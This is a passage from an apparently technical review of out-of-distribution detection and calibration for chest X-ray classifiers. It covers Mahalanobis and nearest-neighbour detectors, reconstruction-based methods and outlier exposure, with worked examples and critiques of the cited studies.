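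In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shortcuts behind confident mistakes. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on CheXpert to recognise pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert covers inpatients and outpatients at Stanford Hospital, while *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes MIMIC-CXR as intensive-care images. The same software extracted both collections' labels from radiology reports, so the two are fairly comparable.

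DenseNet-121 gave 18 pneumothorax cases in MIMIC-CXR a probability of at least 90%. In 15 of these cases, the heat map of the regions behind the prediction centred on the upper right lung. The network was equally confident that eight X-rays labelled as having no pneumothorax did show one, and all eight heat maps centred on the same area. Zhang, Lam and colleagues suggest that CheXpert contains many lungs that collapsed after doctors inserted a catheter on the right side, so the network may have learned to recognise the location instead of the disease. This is plausible, but the team did not check the causes, and eight heat maps are limited evidence.

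They also argue that the shortcut explains why DenseNet-121 had a higher AUROC for pneumothorax on CheXpert (0.935 against 0.914) but a lower one on MIMIC-CXR (0.810 against 0.836). The CheXpert test had only 202 images, however. At the paper's 3.5% prevalence, about seven of them showed a pneumothorax, so DenseNet-121's higher score on CheXpert could easily be due to chance.

### Calibration under dataset shift

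A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups the $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

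If a classifier makes 100 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 80 right, its ECE is 0.15.

A classifier can lose its calibration at a new hospital even if it uses no shortcuts. Suppose the two-feature classifier is perfectly calibrated where both classes are equally common. At (2, 0), the odds in favour of class A are about 55 to 1, a probability of 98.2%. At a hospital where only one patient in ten belongs to class A, the odds are nine times lower, about 6 to 1. The true probability there is 86%, but the classifier still outputs 98.2%. Shortcuts make this worse, because a feature that almost always accompanied the disease in training may have little connection with it elsewhere.

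In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared remedies for miscalibration on eight tasks, using 420 trained networks. For chest X-rays, the networks learned to separate "no finding" from "disease" on 129,732 CheXpert images. They then measured calibration on another 38,192 CheXpert images and on 25,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, which differed from CheXpert in scanners, patients and disease frequency.

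The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. The developer chooses $T$ on held-out images after training. Values of $T$ above 1 lower the confidence and values below 1 raise it, without changing the predicted class.

For single networks, adding unrelated pictures when choosing $T$ improved calibration on the shifted images in all eight tasks, including the chest X-rays. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten calibration images and treated all classes as equally likely for each one. These photographs push $T$ upwards, since a higher $T$ brings the probabilities closer to equal, and this counteracts overconfidence at the new hospital. But the same $T$ also lowers confidence on familiar images, which explains why better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on the original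 source, as it did for the chest X-rays.

Networks that started from foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad image collections, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the calibration method. Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped. This worked best when each network was calibrated before averaging and the texture photographs were left out. One method adjusted $T$ for each image according to its distance from known embeddings, which is similar to what a latent-space detector measures, but it made little difference on the chest X-rays.

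Zhang, Lam and colleagues tried ordinary temperature scaling between the same two collections. They chose $T$ on the 202 CheXpert images and applied it to MIMIC-CXR:

| Network and finding | $T$ | ECE before → after | Confidence when wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
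| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

The paper emphasises that confidence in wrong answers rose in all four cases. This was inevitable because $T$ was below 1, and dividing by such a number moves every probability away from 50%, whether the answer is right or wrong. The more informative result is that the networks were underconfident on CheXpert, so calibrating them there raised their confidence without consistently improving calibration on MIMIC-CXR. A shift does not always make calibration worse. Before any scaling, the ECE of ResNet-50 for pneumothorax fell from 0.080 on CheXpert to 0.022 on MIMIC-CXR, while for pleural effusion it rose from 0.100 to 0.181.

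Even good calibration would not make confidence a good OOD detector. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell an enlarged heart from a pneumothorax on CheXpert images, then tested it on X-rays of patients with fractures. The classifier was reasonably calibrated on the two training conditions, yet its confidence separated the fracture images from images of those conditions with an AUROC of only 0.678. A second classifier, trained on lung opacity and pleural effusion, had an AUROC of 0.458 on images of fractures and pneumonia, so it tended to be slightly more confident about the conditions it was not trained on.

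With two classes, temperature scaling cannot improve these figures, because it changes all the confidences without changing their order. When Berger and colleagues applied a temperature of 1,000, the first AUROC stayed at 0.678 and the second fell to 0.444, probably because of rounding. In the two-feature example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence at both (2, 0) and (2, 2) from 0.982 to 0.881.

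## How does a detector measure distance in latent space?

The classifier in the two-feature example is equally confident about the typical class A image at (2, 0) and the image with unfamiliar grain at (2, 2). But their embeddings differ, and a latent-space detector can measure that difference.

### From training images to a threshold

Setting up a latent-space detector usually takes five steps:

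1. Choose a layer of the finished network, usually the second-to-last one.
2. Run every training image through the network once and save the embeddings.
3. Fit a reference to these embeddings, such as the average and spread of each class. Some methods simply keep all the embeddings.
4. Run a new image through the same network and compute how far its embedding lies from the reference.
5. Compute the same distance for ID images held back from training, and set the threshold so that it accepts a chosen share of them, often 95%.

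Earlier layers output a stack of grids instead of a list, and each grid records where in the image one pattern occurs. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) reduces each grid to its average. This reduces computation but weakens the signal from patterns that occur in only a small part of the image. If a marker in the corner of an X-ray produces a response of 1 in one cell of a 7-by-7 grid and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 0.02.

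The threshold has to be set on held-out images because training images lie too close to a reference built from them. With a nearest-neighbour method, for example, every training image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. The network adds to the problem because its embeddings often cluster tightly around their class averages on training images but not on test images (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*).

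### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from an average, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. Lee and colleagues proposed it as a way to detect unfamiliar images with any trained softmax classifier. Let $f(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, $N_c$ the number of training images in class $c$, and $N$ the total. The reference consists of one mean per class and a single covariance matrix:

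$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}$$

The covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature and records which features rise and fall together. Because the formula subtracts each image's own class mean, the matrix describes the spread within classes, and all classes share it. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

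$$D^2(x) = \min_c\; \bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

Taking the square root leaves the ranking of the images unchanged and gives a distance in standard deviations, which is easier to read.

Suppose that within each class of the two-feature example, $z_1$ has a variance of 1, $z_2$ has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The distance from the class A mean is then $\sqrt{(z_1-2)^2/1 + z_2^2/0.25}$.

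| Embedding | Softmax confidence | Ordinary distance from the nearest mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.982 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 2 | 4 |
| (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the squared distance of a two-feature image from its class mean exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives $t \approx 5.99$, a distance of about 2.45. The images at (2, 2) and (4, 0) both lie 2 units from the mean, but the detector rejects the first because 2 units are four standard deviations of $z_2$, and accepts the second because they are only two of $z_1$. The detector also accepts the image at (0, 0), for which the classifier assigns equal probability to both classes. Softmax confidence would flag this image, but a hospital that used only the distance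 would get no warning.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian embeddings. If the embeddings in each class are Gaussian and all classes share a covariance matrix, the probability of each class given the embedding has exactly the softmax form. They concluded that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too, but the softmax form doesn't imply Gaussian features. In the example, $z_2$ has no effect on the logits, so it could have any distribution without changing the predictions.

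In practice, the embeddings of a class often don't follow the assumed Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to their classifier's embeddings and rejected a Gaussian shape for every class. A threshold set on held-out images still accepts about 95% of similar images, whatever their distribution, but the accepted region has the wrong shape, so unfamiliar images may fall inside it. Dinari and Freifeld (2022), in *Variational- and metric-based deep latent space for out-of-distribution detection*, report that many OOD points lie within the Gaussians of known classes.

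The detector that Lee and colleagues recommended also had two additions to the formula. One changes each pixel of the incoming image slightly, in the direction that reduces its distance, before computing the score. The other combines the scores from several layers in a weighted sum. They tested both on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with pictures of house numbers as OOD images:

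| Score | OOD images accepted (FPR@95) |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 45.5% |
| With pixel changes | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 8.6% |
| With both | 3.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the additions, whose settings Lee and colleagues chose using 1,000 ID photographs and 1,000 of the house numbers. A hospital cannot collect images from a scanner it has not yet encountered. When the team chose the settings using artificially altered ID photographs instead of house numbers, the full method accepted 24.2% of the house numbers. For a network trained on a hundred classes, the same change raised the share accepted from 8.1% to 58.1%.

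### Many features and few images

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate when the embedding is long. With 1,024 features, it has 524,800 separate values to estimate. Mai and Hall used 509 X-rays. After we subtract the two class means, 509 embeddings can vary in at most 507 directions. In the other 517 directions, the estimated variance is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

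A good estimate of the covariance matrix needs many more images than features. By construction, the squared distances of the training images from their own class means average exactly $d$, the number of features. For new ID images with Gaussian features, the average is larger by a factor of roughly $N/(N-d)$, where $N$ is the number of training images. With 2,000 training images and 1,024 features, it is about twice as large, so a threshold set on the training images would reject nearly every new ID X-ray. With 20,000 training images, the difference is about 5%. Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects for this difference, but the covariance matrix is still noisy, and directions whose variance is underestimated still get too much weight.

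Lee and colleagues report that their detector kept working well when they trained the network on fewer photographs. But that experiment changed both the network and the covariance estimate, so it does not isolate the effect of the estimate.

Developers can reduce the number of features with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier keep enough of these directions to preserve a fixed share of the variance. (Residual scores do the reverse and measure the part of an embedding that PCA leaves out.) Another option is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that gives every feature the same variance:

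$$\hat\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\, s^2 I$$

Here $s^2$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. Any $\lambda$ above zero makes the matrix invertible. If $\lambda = 1$, the result is ordinary distance up to a scale factor, so the images at (2, 2) and (4, 0) would again be equally far from the class mean.

A detector can also miss a change in a single feature when the embedding is long, even with a perfect covariance estimate. With 1,024 Gaussian features, a familiar image typically lies about 32 units from its class mean, and the 95% cut-off is about 33.2. A shift of four standard deviations in one direction, like that of the image at (2, 2), adds 16 to an otherwise ordinary image's squared distance, which averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. The detector would flag about 10% of such shifted images, compared with 5% of familiar ones.

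### The length of the embedding

The performance of Mahalanobis distance varies widely between networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two networks trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. The test used a set of OOD photographs whose creators had checked them for objects from those categories. The detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of the photographs with the more accurate network and 31.3% with the other.

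They traced the difference to the length of the embeddings, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. If a class's embeddings were Gaussian with so many features, they would all have nearly the same length. In the more accurate network, the lengths varied a lot within and between classes. A shared covariance matrix fits such data badly because it is too wide for some classes and too narrow for others. The detector then gave short embeddings small distances whether or not the images were familiar. An entirely black image often activates few features and so has a short embedding. In the two-feature example, an image with no activation would land at (0, 0), inside the cut-off.

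Mahalanobis++ divides every embedding by its length before anything else happens:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

The developer estimates the class means and covariance matrix from these normalised embeddings, and normalises the embedding of each new image too. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, this lowered the average FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein also tested three networks on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. The original score failed on 5, 10 or 14 kinds, depending on the network, and the normalised score failed on none. Normalisation made the average result worse for three of the 44 networks. In two of these, the embedding lengths already behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts, so there was little to correct.

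Mahalanobis++ cannot flag an image that is unusual only in the length of its embedding. In the example, (2, 0) and (4, 0) both become (1, 0). If a washed-out X-ray produced a shorter embedding that pointed in the usual direction, the method would accept it. Müller and Hein worked with everyday photographs, so their averages do not show how often this happens with X-rays.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

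The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method of Sun and colleagues needs neither class means nor a covariance matrix. It normalises the embeddings to a length of 1, computes the ordinary distance from the new embedding $z^*$ to every training embedding, and sorts the distances. The score is the $k$-th smallest:

$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

When embeddings are normalised to length 1, the squared distance between two of them equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so kNN compares only their directions. Normalising was essential on ImageNet, where the detector accepted nearly all the OOD images without it.

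The method makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it assumes that a familiar image has at least $k$ similar training images. Suppose $k$ is 50 and the training set includes 30 X-rays of patients with an unusual implant. The fiftieth nearest neighbour of a new X-ray with that implant must then be an X-ray without it. If the implant strongly affects the embedding, that neighbour can be far away, and the detector may flag the image even though the training set included similar ones. If $k$ is very small, a few corrupted training images are enough to make similar corrupted images look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose a $k$ of 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best $k$ fell to 10 and the results hardly changed.

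Storing embeddings takes a manageable amount of space. With 1,024 features per image and four bytes per feature, embeddings of the 112,528 X-rays in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset I would need about 460 megabytes, compared with about 4 megabytes for the means and covariance matrix. Searching the embeddings is also fast. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues took 7 milliseconds to classify an image, or 10 with a search through all the training embeddings. Their Mahalanobis implementation took 36 milliseconds.

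On CIFAR-10, kNN accepted 29% of OOD images on average and Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%, but the results varied widely with the type of image. Mahalanobis distance accepted only 9% of the house numbers, compared with 28% for kNN, but 84% of the photographs of places, compared with 48% for kNN. Mahalanobis distance did better in Müller and Hein's larger comparison of 44 networks, where kNN accepted 48.9% of OOD images, the original Mahalanobis distance 42.5% and the normalised version 34.9%.

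Part of the disagreement may come from normalisation, which means dividing each embedding by its length. Sun and colleagues normalised for kNN, but the original Mahalanobis method does not. One of Müller and Hein's networks used contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of each class together. On that network, the detector accepted 95.5% of OOD images with the original Mahalanobis distance, 44.5% with the normalised version and 47.0% with kNN, so normalising mattered much more than the choice between class means and neighbours. But on a similar network, Sun and colleagues found that kNN beat another Mahalanobis method by 25 percentage points, so the test images and the details of the fit must matter as well.

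### Features that the network has discarded

All these detectors depend on the difference being present in the embedding. Delete $z_2$ from the two-feature example, and the image at (2, 2) becomes simply 2, the mean of class A. Its Mahalanobis distance falls from 4 to 0. The image with the strange grain now looks more typical than almost any training image, and no other formula or threshold could separate it from them. (With one feature, the 95% cut-off falls to 1.96, so the detector now narrowly rejects the image that was at (4, 0), still at distance 2.)

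A developer can cause this loss by accident. Over both classes together, $z_1$ has a variance of 5, because the class means are far apart, and $z_2$ has a variance of 0.25. The first feature therefore accounts for just over 95% of the total variance, so a PCA that keeps 95% would drop the second.

More often, the network loses the information during training because keeping $z_2$ would not improve its predictions. In long training, the embeddings of each class can contract towards a single point, which is called neural collapse. A completely collapsed two-class network would put every training image at one of two points, whatever scanner it came from. Kim and Yoon (2026) note in *MahaVar* that networks rarely collapse completely in practice. Partial collapse can help detection, since an image of an unfamiliar object may fall in the empty space between tight clusters. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier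 cite work that found better OOD detection with stronger collapse. But the detector cannot tell an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if both have the same embedding.

Shortcuts cause the same failure. The X-ray of healthy lungs that landed at (2, 0) because of its marker would have a distance of zero, so the detector would not flag the image, even though the classifier is confidently wrong about it.

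Some extensions of Mahalanobis distance remove useful information that the embedding contains. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein also tested, subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. In the example, this gives −0.8 for both (2, 0) and (2, 2), because the contribution of $z_2$ cancels out. If a new scanner changes only features that do not differ between the diagnoses, the relative score could miss the change for the same reason.

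Kim and Yoon's MahaVar adds a term for how much an image's distances to the different classes vary. They observed that a familiar image is usually close to one class and far from the others, while an OOD image is fairly far from every class. The method improved results on collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. With only two classes, the variation depends entirely on the gap between two squared distances. In the example, the gap is 16 for both (2, 0) and (2, 2), and 32 for (4, 0). The extra term is therefore largely another version of softmax confidence, and only the original distance could flag the strange grain. A classifier for COVID-19 against pneumonia would probably gain little from the term.

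### Reconstruction error

Another family of detectors uses networks trained to reproduce images rather than classify them. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $E$, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called its code, and a decoder $G$, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training on ID images reduces the reconstruction error, for instance $\lVert x - G(E(x))\rVert^2$. According to *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), these detectors rely on the assumption that an autoencoder trained only on ID images cannot reconstruct OOD images well. They need no diagnostic labels, and training encourages the encoder to keep any detail that helps rebuild the image, whether or not it helps with a diagnosis.

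The codes form a latent space of their own, so an autoencoder provides two scores, the reconstruction error and the distance of the code from the training codes. Treat the two features of the example as the two pixels of a tiny image, and train an autoencoder on class A with a code of one number. The best linear code keeps $z_1$, which varies more, and the decoder fills in the average of zero for $z_2$:

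| Image | Reconstruction | Squared error | Mahalanobis distance of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 8 |

The image at (10, 0) is unlike anything in training, but the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, so a detector can flag it only by its latent distance. The detector needs the reconstruction error to flag the image at (2, 2), because the latent distance misses it.

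Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, observed the same problem with real autoencoders, each trained on images of a single handwritten digit. The autoencoder trained on zeros reconstructed some other digits better than about half of the test zeros. The team suggested that these digits, like the image at (10, 0), had codes far from the training codes but in a region where the decoder still worked.

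They therefore added the two scores, each divided by its standard deviation on held-out familiar digits. The combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 for the digit 3. For the digit 5, it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. That autoencoder's code had only two numbers, probably too few to keep different digits apart.

A longer code preserves more detail but makes copying easier. An autoencoder whose code is as long as the image can learn to reproduce any image exactly, even an unfamiliar one. When Denouden and colleagues used the digit 2 as the familiar class, the AUROC of reconstruction error fell from 0.900 with a code of 4 numbers to 0.652 with 798, the longest they tried. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* favours compressing the latent space as much as possible, so that the codes of in-distribution images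 fill it tightly and leave little room for unfamiliar images.

An unfamiliar image can also score well on both measures. Suppose an X-ray has a new style of marker that covers 20 by 20 pixels, and the encoder ignores it, so the code is normal. Even if the decoder gets all 400 pixels completely wrong, the mean squared error of a 224-by-224 image rises by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary blurring of the ribs could easily hide that increase.

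Disease can be similarly hard to detect. In *CVAD*, Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021) trained detectors on normal chest X-rays and tested whether they could flag X-rays with pneumonia or other abnormalities. A plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.566. A variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each image as a small range of possible codes and tends to produce blurry pictures, had 0.487, no better than chance. Their own design reached 0.696 by adding a second branch for fine detail and a network trained to tell reconstructions from originals. The experiment tested a change in image content, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would recognise images from a new scanner.

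VAEs are among the generative models that estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. A detector can use this estimate to flag improbable images, but Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, and all three assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own photographs of animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

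In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) attribute the failure to the difference between dense regions and typical ones. In a standard Gaussian with 1,024 features, the density is highest at the mean, about $10^{222}$ times as high as at a distance of 32. Yet nearly every sample lies at a distance close to 32, because there is far more space there. An image near the mean would have an extremely high density and still be unlike every training image. Their test compares the likelihoods of a set of images with those typical of the training data, so it can flag values that are too high as well as too low, and it detected several of the difficult cases. Mahalanobis detectors normally flag only large distances, so they don't flag an embedding that is unusually close to a class mean.

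## Can detectors reject the wrong body part or the wrong view?

A knee X-ray differs from a chest X-ray in nearly every feature a network computes, so rejecting it is about the easiest task for a latent-space detector. A lateral chest X-ray, taken from the side, is somewhat harder to reject because it shows the same organs from another angle. Early studies of detectors for chest X-rays tested them on both kinds of image.

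### An emphysema classifier and X-rays from a Dutch hospital

In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on 38,353 frontal X-rays from ChestX-ray14 to recognise emphysema, a disease that destroys the air sacs of the lung. They recorded the training images' features at five depths in the network and measured each new image's Mahalanobis distance from those features. They did not use the diagnoses to calculate this distance, so it needs no class means. The ID test images were 21,176 other X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The OOD images were 14,821 X-rays from the team's own hospital in the Netherlands, showing lateral chests, heads, arms, legs and abdomens, along with frontal chests that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs.

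The distance had an AUROC of 0.99 at the third depth, compared with 0.80 for the classifier's confidence. Deeper layers had lower AUROCs. Çallı and colleagues suggest that the layers up to the third depth describe the image and the later ones turn that description into a diagnosis. The later layers may therefore have dropped details that don't help recognise emphysema but would help identify a knee. The 0.99 is the best of five results on the test images, so a hospital that has to choose a layer in advance might get a slightly lower AUROC.

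At a threshold that caught 99% of the OOD images, every image the detector missed was a lateral view. The paper reports that the detector caught 90% of the lateral views. If that figure refers to the same threshold, the roughly 148 missed images were a tenth of the lateral views, so only about 1,500 of the 14,821 OOD images were lateral. The overall detection rate would have been lower if a larger proportion of the OOD images had been lateral views.

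The test also has the flaw that undermined the COVID-19 datasets, because all the ID images came from the NIH and all the OOD images from the Dutch hospital. A detector that recognised only the hospital could have scored just as well. Çallı and colleagues list the different sources as a limitation. Including good frontal chest X-rays from the Dutch hospital would have tested for this, because a detector that responds to body part and view should accept them.

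*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that detectors respond to the view itself. In one experiment, the ID images were lateral chest X-rays from PadChest, and the wrongly prepared images were frontal views and children's X-rays from the same collection. Many of the methods still separated the two groups adequately, although they could not rely on differences between collections.

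### Training on examples of OOD images

In 2022, Wollek and colleagues tested CheXnet on X-rays of other body parts. They report that the classifier alone rejected none of them and had an AUROC of 0.5, as expected for a classifier with no rejection rule. Using the highest logit as a score gave an average AUROC of 0.726, so the classifier's outputs did contain some information about whether an image was familiar. Mahalanobis distance, computed from the second-to-last layer, reached 0.982.

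Their own method, in-distribution voting, needs OOD images during training. It works as follows:

1. Add a fifteenth output, "no finding", to CheXnet's fourteen findings.
2. Train on chest X-rays and OOD images together. A healthy chest has a target of 1 for "no finding", while an OOD image has a target of 0 for all fifteen outputs.
3. Set a threshold for each output, using held-out images of both kinds.
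4. Accept a new image if at least one output exceeds its threshold, and reject it otherwise.

The extra output separates a healthy chest, which should get one vote, from a knee, which should get none.

The test used 22,433 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 3,860 images from each of three other collections. IRMA covers many body parts, MURA the upper limbs, and Bone Age the hands of children. The AUROCs below for voting come from networks trained with 3,088 OOD images:

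| Method | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Voting, trained on photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| Voting, trained on IRMA | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Voting, trained on both | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Although the photographs were everyday pictures from ImageNet rather than medical images, they improved detection. With all 217,818 available photographs, the detection AUROCs rose to between 0.97 and 1.00, but the network's average AUROC for the chest findings fell from 0.830 to 0.802. Training with 3,088 OOD images caused no clear drop of this kind.

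The choice of examples mattered as much as their number. A network trained with 8,179 hand X-rays as its only OOD images detected other hand X-rays perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.71 on the mixed body parts in IRMA. It had evidently learned to reject hands, or perhaps images from the Bone Age collection, much better than other images.

A developer can include every other body part in the OOD training examples, because there are a limited number and hospitals have X-rays of all of them. No such images exist for a scanner that is not yet on the market, so training on OOD examples gives little assurance about new image sources. The network might also have learned to separate images by source, since every ID training image came from the NIH and every OOD one came from somewhere else. Wollek and colleagues removed the chest X-rays from IRMA because they did not want to count them as OOD, but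 those images could have shown whether the network accepts chest X-rays from another source.

Researchers call this general approach outlier exposure. *Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* describes its two most common forms. One trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an OOD image, and the other adds an output class for such images. Cao and colleagues used a simpler version that leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second, small classifier on its features to separate ID from OOD images. It did best on average across their chest, retina and tissue images, and they recommended it as the default. They trained and tested it on different collections. For instance, they drew three of fourteen groups of unrelated images for training and tested on the other eleven. That is a fairer test than holding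 back part of the same collection, but the eleven groups still contained images such as photographs, written digits and limbs.

### Making OOD images artificially

A developer without OOD examples can try to make some. Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2023), in *Know Your Space*, damaged training images so badly that they no longer counted as familiar. They either distorted an image, cut it into 16 patches and shuffled them, or passed it through a large random filter. During training, they pushed a score called the energy up for these images. With logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the energy is

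$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k}$$

so it is low when at least one logit is high.

The method also needs artificial ID examples to stop the detector from rejecting every slightly unusual image. The team fitted a Gaussian to each class in latent space, drew embeddings from its outer edge, and trained the network to give them low energy. On ten collections of medical images, the method had AUROCs between 0.966 and 0.999 for images of another organ or from another imaging method. An earlier method, which creates its artificial OOD examples in latent space instead of by damaging images, had AUROCs between 0.501 and 0.894 on the same task. For classes missing from training, the new method's AUROCs ranged from 0.712 to 0.981.

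None of the ten collections contained chest X-rays, and eight contained only images 28 pixels wide. The artificial damage also resembles a change of body part more than a change of scanner. Shuffling the patches destroys the anatomy but keeps most of the fine texture, whereas a new scanner changes the texture but not the anatomy. The random filters do alter texture, but probably far more than a new scanner would.

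### Recent tests

By 2022, detectors had reached AUROCs of 0.98 and above on wrong body parts, which left little room for improvement. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, addressed the harder problem of lateral views. They trained a GAN to produce frontal chest X-rays from short lists of random numbers. For each new X-ray, their method searches for the list that produces the most similar image. A GAN trained only on frontal views should reproduce a lateral one poorly. When the difference between the two images falls below a set limit, the method takes a fixed number of further steps and then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It flags the X-ray if the p-value is below 0.05.

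Both views came from MIMIC-CXR, so the method could not succeed just by telling two collections apart. The best of five settings reached 97.5% accuracy, with no false alarms and 5% of the lateral views missed. Accuracy at the other settings ranged from 82.5% to 94%. The paper does not give the number of test images or describe a separate set for choosing the setting, so 97.5% is probably optimistic for new X-rays. When the GAN instead learned lateral views and had to flag frontal ones, the best accuracy was 92.5%.

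Karimi and colleagues compared the GAN with only two older techniques. The one based on image histograms was right 73.5% of the time, and the one based on edges in the image was right 83% of the time, slightly more often than the GAN at its worst setting. They did not test Mahalanobis distance or an ordinary classifier trained on both views. The classifier would be the obvious comparison, since MIMIC-CXR has many images of both views, and the networks DeGrave and colleagues trained could distinguish AP from PA views even in a dataset not used to train them.

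Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, also tested whether a detector could reject the wrong body part, but used a newer type of classifier. The classifier combines a convolutional network, which picks up local patterns, with a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the image. They trained it on chest X-rays from VinBigData, a Vietnamese collection, and tested the detector on 400 chest X-rays from that collection and 400 limb X-rays from a public fracture dataset.

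The detector uses four scores. Three come from the classifier's outputs (its highest probability, its average uncertainty and its energy) and had AUROCs of about 0.96 to 0.97. The fourth, a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how features vary together, had an AUROC of 0.991. The detector flags an image if any score passes its threshold. It flagged all 400 limb X-rays and wrongly flagged 14 of the chest X-rays. The classifier labeled one of the limb X-rays, of a foot, as "no finding".

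The 14 false alarms amount to 3.5%, which is lower than expected. Almughamisi and colleagues set each of the four thresholds to flag 5% of a sample of chest X-rays. A rule that flags an image when it crosses any of them should flag at least 5% of similar images, and up to 20% if the scores rarely flag the same ones. The test images came from the same validation split as that sample, so the 3.5% is probably luck, and a hospital should expect a higher rate.

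### Why a knee is easier than a chest from another hospital

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations over all the features, so it is very good at detecting images that deviate slightly in every feature. In the earlier example with 1,024 Gaussian features, the detector missed most images that were shifted by four standard deviations in a single feature. Shifting every feature by only half a standard deviation raises the squared distance by 256, and the detector flags nearly all of those images. An image of a knee probably differs from the training images in a great many features. A chest X-ray from another hospital may differ in many or only a few, and we can't tell which from a detector's success with knees.

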